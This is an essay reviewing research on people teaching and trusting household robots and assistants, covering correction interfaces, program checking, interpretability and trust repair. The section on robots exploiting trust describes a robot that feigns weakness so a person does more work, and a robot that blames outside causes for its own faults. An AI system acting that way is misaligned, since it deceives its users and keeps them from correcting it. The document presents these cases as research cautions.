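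People would probably catch fewer errors at home than in the SOVITE study, where participants knew they were looking for mistakes and most of what they saw contained one. If an assistant were wrong only once in 20 commands, its user might start approving everything out of habit. Muir and Moray's operators also watched automation less closely when they trusted it. Because the SOVITE study had no comparison group, it can't show how much SOVITE improved on an ordinary assistant. It also can't show how well beginners would manage, since eight of its ten participants already used voice assistants.

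SOVITE's repairs also last only for the current conversation, so they correct one use of a routine without changing what the assistant learned. Someone who tells it that "find a place for tonight" means a hotel, not a restaurant, may have to tell it again the next day.

The method depends on people knowing roughly what the app's screens should look like. A household robot washing up has no equally familiar screens to show them. It could show a photograph of the counter with the chosen mug outlined, but no single picture would show that it would leave the tap running.

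### Packing gift bags with Vocal Sandbox

Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Sandbox*, applied teaching by decomposition to a real robot arm. A language model turns spoken requests into plans made from commands the robot already has. If someone says "pack the candy in the bag" and the robot has no such command, it asks them to teach it. They might answer, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." The model then writes a new command, which amounts to

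pack(obj): pickup(obj); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()

In the new command, the candy has become a blank that other objects can fill, while the gift bag has stayed fixed, just as the mug became a blank and the sink stayed fixed in Karamcheti and colleagues' 2020 system. Unlike that system, this robot can use the new command immediately, without retraining.

A screen shows the words the robot heard, its plan and the object it has picked out in the camera image. Suppose someone asks for the candy and the robot is about to pack a ball. If the plan is pack(ball), the language model produced the wrong plan, and the user can reword the request. If the plan is pack(candy) but the marker in the image is on the ball, the vision system picked out the wrong object, and the user can click on the candy. The user can also cancel the plan before the robot moves.

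Eight people with no expertise in the system used it to fill gift bags with candy, Play-Doh and a toy car while they copied out a 96-word card by hand. Each person assembled four bags with each of three versions of the robot. One version couldn't learn, another could learn new commands but not how to find objects, and the full version could learn both.

Grannen and colleagues report that people spent 22.1% less time supervising the full system than the baselines. The full system also carried out 19.7% more actions per spoken command and had 67.1% fewer failed actions. Users taught it 17 new high-level commands, such as "pack".

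The full version had significantly fewer failures than even the version that could learn new commands. People therefore needed to correct the robot's vision errors as well as teach and read its plans. When the researchers later tested the vision system on the requests from the study, it found the right object 69% of the time. If its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, a robot following a perfect plan with three objects would find all three only about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). Newer vision models may do much better, but the plan would still look the same whether or not they found the right object.

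While assembling the first two bags, many users noticed that the robot was particularly bad at finding the Play-Doh. They taught it a command for assembling a whole bag that left the Play-Doh until last, so they could work on the card and step in only at the end. This is close to calibrated trust, because they relied on the robot for the candy and the car but watched it with the Play-Doh.

In a questionnaire, people preferred the full version to the one that couldn't learn on most measures, including ease of use and helpfulness, but not significantly on trust or predictability. Grannen and colleagues suggest that any robot acting on its own becomes somewhat less predictable. The size of the preference is uncertain, because the 2024 paper puts the advantage in ease of use at 20.6% and the 2025 version of the paper, *Vocal Sandbox*, puts it at 31.2%.

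All three versions seem to have had the screen, so the experiment tested the value of teaching the robot but not of seeing its plan. It also didn't measure how often people caught a wrong plan before approving it. Participants had a sheet describing the robot's basic commands and practised on another job first, so they started out knowing more about what the robot could do than many owners would.

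One of the researchers put the robot to its most complex use, spending two hours teaching it camera movements for an animated Lego film. The robot used taught movements to shoot 43% of the film's 232 frames. An expert can evidently build a large set of commands this way, but the gift-bag study is the better guide to what ordinary users would do.

### When a language model writes the program

A language model can also write the whole program from a plain request. This saves the owner from breaking a job into steps, but leaves them to check a program they didn't write. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, point out that beginners find such code difficult to verify. Even a readable command like `move_to(x, y, z)` can hide a danger, because it specifies where the arm will go but not how fast it will move or what it might hit on the way.

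Their tool therefore checks the robot's motion instead of its code. It simulates the program and runs five automatic checks on the arm's path. They look for collisions, excessive speed, movements that take up too much space, places where the arm could pinch someone, and fast movements in the direction the gripper's fingers are pointing. To check speed, the software divides the distance that a part of the arm moves by the time it takes:

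speed = |p(t) − p(t−1)| / Δt

Here p(t) is the part's position at time t, p(t−1) is its position at the previous moment, and Δt is the time between them. If the part moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 metres per second. This is above the recommended limit of 1 metre per second, so the user gets a plain-language warning and a suggestion to slow the arm down. They can press a "Fix" button to have the language model revise the program, then read the new version and run the simulation again.

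Kim and colleagues gave some of their 18 participants this tool and the others a language model without the checks. Programs from the first group had fewer safety violations and ran better on a real robot arm. People may therefore be able to improve a program without fully understanding its code, if something else finds and explains the faults.

But these checks cover only general hazards and don't test whether the program does what its owner wants. A program that washed the mug and left the tap running could pass all five. The collision check also relies on a file that lists where objects are, so it could miss a glass that someone had just put down in the robot's path.

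Kim and colleagues compared a language model checking its own code with separate checks based on the same rules. Across three tasks, the programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 when the model checked itself and 7.7 with the separate checks, though the separate checks used all five permitted attempts every time. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense because the separate checks had access to the simulated motion, while the model had only the code.

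BETR-GUI gives people a larger part in building the robot's routine. They describe a goal in words or by dragging blocks, and see a picture of the finished job. An AI assistant then suggests behaviour trees, which people can edit, run in a simulation or send back for improvement. They can also lock the parts they want to keep.

In a study with 60 participants, people solved tasks better with the full assistant than without it, and better than the assistant did alone, so they were able to improve on its suggestions. But a good tree needed only about 15 nodes, and nothing unexpected happened in the simulation. Early tests had shown that people couldn't build trees that handled random events in the 15 minutes they had for each task. In a real kitchen, a mug might already be in the sink or someone might have moved the rack, so a tree would need many more branches for its owner to check.

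Plain language could make that checking easier. *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances* describes software that splits a request such as "swap all my calls on Monday and Tuesday" into simpler sentences before turning each one into code. A person who can't program could check those sentences if the software displayed them. But the code might not match its sentence, and the person would have no way to tell.

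The timing of feedback also matters. Adept, a tool that Gervasio, Haines and colleagues (2011) describe in *How to Serve Soup*, originally made people finish a demonstration before they could edit the result. In evaluations, users wanted more feedback while the software was learning, so the team let them alternate between demonstrating and editing. *Cocobo* (2024) also lets people make changes as they go, by selecting steps in a flowchart and discussing them with a language model.

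### Looking inside a neural policy

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It has no steps to read, so researchers look for meaningful patterns in its internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

At each layer, the network represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for a second list, v, that corresponds to something they can name, such as speed. They can then test it by adding it to the network's activity while the robot is working. In its simplest form, this is

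h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If the robot slows down as α increases, the pattern helps to control its speed and doesn't just happen to accompany slow movements.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found patterns for speed and direction by comparing the network's activity with its representations of words. Changing these patterns changed the robot's behaviour in real time, without retraining. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), other researchers have changed how high a robot moves and found patterns for the spatial relationship between an object and its destination. The paper still calls this area "significantly underexplored".

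An owner might want the robot to carry full mugs more slowly, but a speed control would also slow down everything else it did, unless something turned the control on only for full mugs. Owners also need to check rules such as "turn off the tap before leaving the sink", which are much more complex than speed or height.

Researchers can choose a feature in advance, such as the height of the gripper, and compare what they find in the network with the gripper's measured height. This test is reliable, but it only covers features they thought to look for. They can also use sparse autoencoders, which separate the network's activity into many features without being told what to find. Someone then has to work out what each feature means from the situations in which it is most active. A feature that is active whenever the robot sees a mug might stand for mugs, for handles or for anything on the draining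 board, which is the same problem the owner of the robot that shelved a red mug had.

Even an accurate reading of the network can falsely reassure users. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activity, to test whether robot policies had connected words with the right things in the scene. The probes recovered this information more than 99% of the time. The paper concludes that the problem lay in the later part of the network, which produces actions. A display based on such a probe could therefore correctly show that the robot had identified a mug even when the robot was about to do the wrong thing with it.

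People usually correct a neural policy by giving it more demonstrations, which can disturb what it already does well. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) instead uses a few demonstrations to adjust selected attention heads, the parts of a network that control which information it uses. Changing only these heads might protect other skills. But the method requires access to the network's weights, which the maker of a household robot may not provide, and the researchers tested it on only one robot arm.

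These experiments examined networks and robots' behaviour, so they don't show whether an owner could understand such a feature, notice that it was wrong or use it to correct a lesson. To find out, researchers would have to give people a policy with a known fault and see whether a display of its features helped them find the fault.

For now, it may be more practical to keep the plan readable and use neural networks only for parts of the job, such as finding the candy. Grannen and colleagues argue that this division would be useful even if a single network could do everything, because it lets people see which part failed. But this approach limits what people can teach. Vocal Sandbox builds routines from skills learned from a few clicks or a single demonstration, and it struggles with jobs that need a delicate touch, such as helping someone to bathe.

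## Does transparency prevent the loss of trust, and is the trust it preserves deserved?

A robot that explains a surprising action can keep trust that it would otherwise lose. Explanations seem to protect trust less when the robot fails, and researchers have hardly tested them on robots taught by their own users. The trust that an explanation preserves isn't always deserved. In one experiment, people who heard a robot's explanation trusted it about as much when it was heading for quicksand as when it had found a shortcut.

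### A robot that left the planned route

The clearest test is in *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024). In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. They had already practised the route, which crossed a river by a bridge. During the mission itself, the robot turned off this route before the river came into view. It gave half the participants no explanation and told the others that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

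Participants rated the robot's ability, goodwill and integrity on a seven-point scale at four moments in the mission. After the unexpected turn, trust fell among people who got no explanation but stayed stable among those who got one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the two groups.

The researchers also varied how the mission ended. Half of each group crossed the dry riverbed and arrived two minutes early, while the other half met quicksand and missed the helicopter. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose mission had failed. Failure reduced trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself. The final ratings of a robot that explained itself and failed weren't significantly different from those of a silent robot that succeeded.

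The explanation therefore prevented the loss of trust caused by the surprise, but not the loss caused by the failure. If the owner of a taught robot sees it carry a mug past the sink, an explanation might stop them losing trust before they know how the job will turn out. The same explanation may help much less once the robot has put the mug in the fridge.

The explaining robot also gave spoken updates throughout both missions, while the other robot never spoke, so the voice itself could have affected trust. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely because the updates made no difference to trust during practice. But a voice may reassure people more when something unexpected happens. Participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment measured how much they trusted it but not whether they would choose to rely on it.

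### When the explanation comes with bad news

An explanation may take time to work. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when they called it, because it was helping someone else out of the building. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and gave the others the real reason. It became available again after 30 seconds. The table shows how much players trusted the robot on a scale from 1 to 10.

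| What the robot said | Before the call | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone evacuate first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups after the call, but later recovered almost completely among players who had heard the reason. Measuring trust only straight after the call would have missed almost all of the explanation's effect.

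The explanation in Kox and colleagues' experiment may have worked immediately because it led people to expect something better than the original plan, whereas Webb and colleagues' players got a good reason but still had no help with the fire. The robot in the game could also have come but was unwilling to, so the result may not apply to a robot that doesn't know how to wash a pan.

The benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. "I'm busy" is a rather rude reply, and players might have recovered faster from a polite one that gave no reason. Webb and colleagues also gave players a 20-question trust survey before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls were nearly the same size, so the survey is only weak evidence that the explanation helped.

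### Apologies and sad faces

Robots can also try to restore trust by apologising. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by giving people information, though experiments on both have had mixed results. An apology doesn't tell an owner what the robot has learned, so if apologies restore trust as well as explanations do, owners may not need that information to trust the robot again.

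In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), the robot that apologised for dropping an egg did well. A humanoid robot called BERT2 played three candidates for a job as a kitchen assistant, handing 21 people polystyrene eggs for a pretend omelette. One candidate worked silently and dropped nothing. Another was also silent but dropped an egg, then tried a different way of handing it over. The third dropped an egg too, but it could talk. It said sorry, looked sad and warned people that it would try something different.

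People rated their trust in the talking robot at 2.66 out of 5, compared with 2.00 for the silent one that made the same mistake. The flawless robot scored 2.57, not significantly different from the talking robot. Fifteen of the 21 people would have given the talking robot the job, although working with it took about 50% longer.

This robot differed from the silent ones in several ways, so we can't tell which of them helped. It asked whether people were ready for each egg, so they knew when to hold out a hand, and several people found this useful. But its sad face made people feel sorry for it. One participant told the robot it had the job and then chose another candidate on the questionnaire, and a second wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. Some of the extra trust may have been sympathy.

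The experiment with the glad expressions, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, also tested an expressive apology after the robot failed. After the apology, most of the lost trust returned in the delivery task, but only part of it returned in the information-gathering task. Every participant got the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it. In the betting experiment by Violette and colleagues, confidence recovered after two successes without an apology.

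*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises all lost their ability to restore trust as a robot's failures accumulated. If a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than it did after simpler attempts at repair. An owner whose robot keeps misinterpreting "wash the mug" also sees repeated failures, so studies of a single failure may overstate how useful apologies would be at home. Two of the five studies in Nesset's *Building and breaking trust* (2025) examine repeated failures and repairs, comparing a robot with a human actor.

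### Judging the same action by its explanation

How well a robot explains itself also affects how people judge its actions. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) asked 162 people online to read about a household robot that couldn't do what its user wanted. In one of the six stories, the user asked the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else had told it to keep the counter clear because of wet paint. Each story had four versions. In this one, the robot either did nothing, or put the groceries on the table and gave one of three explanations. Each participant read all four versions of one story.

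| What the robot did | Answers calling its action appropriate | Answers calling its explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| An alternative, naming the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| An alternative, giving the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| An alternative, also saying why it chose it | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The last three versions differed only in the explanation. When the robot gave its reasons, people were much more likely to approve of its action and trusted it significantly more. One participant complained that the vaguest explanation mentioned a conflict with existing rules without saying which rules. But people who read several versions of the same story could easily compare them, which may have exaggerated the differences. The online study also had no version in which the robot chose an alternative without explaining it, so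 it can't show how much trust came from the alternative alone.

A full explanation didn't make people accept everything the robot did. In another story, the user asked the robot to walk the dogs. It couldn't, so it let them out the back door. Across the three explanations, 65% of answers called this inappropriate, often because the dogs could escape or someone could break in. When the robot cited the user's routine as its reason for cleaning the counter, one person found it "creepy" that it knew the routine. An explanation can therefore give people a good reason to trust a robot less.

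Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people who had questioned a real robot about similar stories. Five of the eight who discussed dangerous situations wanted the robot to stop rather than choose an alternative by itself.

### What changes when the user is the teacher

Nobody in these experiments had taught the robot, so the experiments don't directly test the reason Karamcheti and colleagues proposed for why their users went back to basic commands. Teaching could make a robot's explanation more useful, because an owner can respond by correcting the routine, whereas Kox and colleagues' participants could not act on being told that the river was dry.

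Owners may lose trust in a robot even when an explanation shows that their own teaching caused its failure. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with a robot that stopped if they steered it too close to an obstacle. A screen warned them by turning yellow and then red. Seven people still caused a failure, by steering badly or finishing too early, and they trusted the robot significantly less afterwards than the other eight did. The two groups weren't assigned at random, so people who found the robot hard to steer might have trusted it less anyway.

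Researchers also wrote the explanations in these experiments. A taught robot would have to generate its own, which could be wrong, especially if its routine were stored in a neural network. The chair-assembly study did involve real teaching, and people trusted the robot more when a screen showed its plans, but they had also taught it better with the screen. Together, the experiments make it plausible, but don't show, that transparency would help a robot keep its teacher's trust. They also don't show that the teacher would keep using a taught phrase when a basic command was available.

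### Good reasons for a bad route

Explanations can also raise trust in a robot that is about to fail. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, the robot gave the same reason for leaving the route in both versions of the mission, but in one version the reason was wrong because the riverbed hadn't dried out completely. People who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally in both versions until they learned the outcome.

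They couldn't have done better with what they knew, because the explanation gave them the robot's reason but no way to check it. A camera image of the riverbed might have helped them, just as a picture of the chosen object helped users of Vocal Sandbox catch the robot's errors.

An explanation doesn't necessarily make people do whatever a robot recommends. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025), 176 people watched videos of a home healthcare robot telling someone to take their medicine at 4 pm, when the person remembered the time as 5 pm. When questioned, the robot either repeated the information or gave a detailed explanation and showed its records. Participants then said what they would do in that person's place.

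The explanation had no significant effect on their trust or their decisions. Of the people who got it, 59% would have taken the medicine at 4 pm, compared with 69% of those who didn't. It did change what they thought had happened. Without it, half blamed the person's memory, and fewer than 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the person's memory and 35% suspected someone else.

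These suspicions were closely related to what people decided. Among those who blamed the person's memory, 87% found the robot's advice acceptable, compared with 34% of those who thought someone had changed the record. The explanation may therefore have led some people to question the robot, though the study was too small to show a clear effect on their decisions.

Wang and colleagues describe participants' general readiness to follow the robot as overtrust. Whether this label is right is hard to judge, because the story doesn't establish which time was correct. A stored medical schedule may well be more reliable than someone's memory, and participants were weighing a fictional person's memory, not their own.

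### Following a robot that had already failed

An experiment with a fake fire gives stronger evidence of overtrust. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

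The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All of them followed it, even if it had done badly earlier, instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by. They questioned the robot only if it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

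This is almost the opposite of what happened with the simulated household robot, whose users seem to have gone back to commands they knew would work. The volunteers also had a familiar alternative, but they had to choose quickly, and the robot looked like an authority on fires. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people hadn't trusted a robot that had made mistakes. A past failure may therefore matter less when people are under pressure and think the robot knows something they don't.

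The volunteers may not have trusted the robot as much as their behaviour suggests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered whether people followed the robot because they guessed they were in no danger, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes from this line of research that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

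### What a robot can gain from being trusted

People often work out what a robot can do by watching it, and a robot can exploit this. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table. Both want plenty of plates on it, but each prefers the other to carry them. If the robot brings one plate when it could have brought two, a trusting person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings the rest.

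In their model, each side scores a point for every plate on the table and loses points for its own effort:

score = plates on the table − c × (plates carried on each trip)², summed over its trips

Here c is the penalty for effort, which is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. They have two turns. Each can carry up to two plates at a time, but they can't both carry plates in the same turn.

| What happens | Plates on the table | Robot's score | Person's score |
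|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows the robot's costs, and it carries two plates twice | 4 | 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 | 4 |
| The robot carries one plate, then the person carries two | 3 | 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 | 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 |

The robot does better by seeming less capable, while the person's score is halved. Suspicion doesn't always help. A suspicious person won't be fooled if they already have good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot, but they will still end up carrying two plates if they consider a wide range of difficulty levels equally likely.

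The researchers tried a similar strategy on ten people who were helping a virtual robot balance a pole on a moving cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by tipping the pole over so that people would do more of the balancing. People rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 and 5.05 out of 7. But they were much less likely to think that the second robot was trying to keep the pole upright, even though it was. They were partly right that its goal differed from theirs, since it was also trying to make them do more of the work.

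Such behaviour can be useful. A rehabilitation robot that does too much for a patient may slow their recovery, and in one of Losey and Sadigh's simulations the misleading robot reduced the person's costs as well as its own. But the example shows why a robot's designers shouldn't aim only for high trust. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust when it blamed its failure on outside causes. A robot that learned to say whatever restored trust might blame a slippery mug for a fault in its own routine, so its owner would never correct the routine.

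### Why lower trust isn't always more accurate

If explanations can produce too much trust, it may seem safer for people to lose trust after an error. But lower trust can be just as inaccurate. Suppose a robot has learned to wash a mug, and its teacher is about to make ten new requests, such as "wash the pan". The robot will succeed at six of them. Before each request, the teacher estimates its chance of success. A standard way to score these estimates is the mean squared error:

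error = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the estimate for request i, oᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, and n is the number of requests. A lower score is better. A teacher who gives every request a 0.9 chance of success is off by 0.1 on the six successes and by 0.9 on the four failures, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33.

Now suppose an early mistake leads the teacher to cut every estimate to 0.3. The error is (6 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09)/10, which is also 0.33. The teacher has gone from overtrust to undertrust without becoming any more accurate.

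The table adds two other teachers and shows how many commands each would need. As in the earlier calculation, each job takes four basic commands and a failure takes six to undo. A taught phrase therefore takes one command if it succeeds and 11 if it fails, so it is worth using only if its chance of success is above 70%.

| Teacher's estimates | Mean squared error | Commands for all ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
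| 0.9 for every request | 0.33 | 50 |
| 0.3 for every request | 0.33 | 40 |
| 0.6 for every request | 0.24 | 40 |
| 0.9 for the six that will work, 0.1 for the rest | 0.01 | 22 |

The teacher who says 0.6 is right about the robot's average but still does every job with basic commands, because 0.6 is below the threshold. Only the last teacher knows when to use the taught phrase, and that saves a lot of work.

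Accuracy matters less if the robot refuses the four requests instead of getting them wrong. A failed phrase then takes five commands in all, and a phrase is worth trying if its chance of success is above 25%. The first three teachers would try the phrase every time and need 26 commands, only four more than the last teacher.

An apology that raised every estimate from 0.3 back to 0.9 would restore the teacher's trust but leave the error at 0.33. To reduce the error, the robot would have to help the teacher tell which requests it can handle, for example by showing that it had learned to put everything on the mug rack. The teacher could then expect trouble with pans and go on trusting it with cups. A questionnaire about trust in the robot as a whole can't detect this improvement, because the teacher's average trust might not change.

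### Asking people to predict the robot

Researchers can test people's understanding more directly by asking them to predict what a robot will do. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used such tests in an online experiment in which 39 people watched two simulated robots move around simple grids and had to work out what each was trying to do. One robot was a taxi that delivered a package, avoided mud and gained from passing through charging stations. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and charging stations, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

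During the lessons, everyone took short tests on new grids. One group drew the path they expected the robot to take, another also explained their choice, and the last saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then drew the right one. Narayan based the wrong paths on common errors from an earlier study, hoping that explaining them would correct people's misunderstandings, as similar exercises do in mathematics lessons.

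Narayan scored each prediction in two ways. One score recorded only whether the predicted path was as good as the robot's best one. The other, called regret, measured how much worse it was. In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 more for each mud square it crosses, and its best path is an eight-move detour around the mud, which loses 8 points. If one person predicts a six-move path across one mud square, that path loses 9 points, so the regret is 1. If another predicts a six-move path across two mud squares, that path loses 12 points, so the regret is 4. Both people are wrong, but the first has a better idea of how strongly the robot avoids mud.

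Everyone took a final test straight after the lessons, and 30 people took a second test one to two days later. Studying wrong examples made no significant difference to the results of either test. On average, people who had explained their answers or studied wrong examples gave more correct paths on the second test than on the first, while the group that had done neither gave fewer. Narayan suggests that the exercises helped people remember, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for regret). With only eight to 12 people left in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Narayan reports that other researchers, in larger studies, improved people's predictions by making lessons gradually harder and giving feedback on test answers.

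People's sense of what they have learned is a poor substitute for these tests. In Narayan's pilot sessions, people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A prediction test therefore has to include requests that the robot might fail to carry out.

Narayan's participants were learning about finished robots, but the same method would suit a robot that people had taught. Before each new request, its owner could say what they expected it to do and how likely it was to succeed. Both answers are necessary because a real robot, unlike the simulated taxi, may fail to complete the move it chooses.
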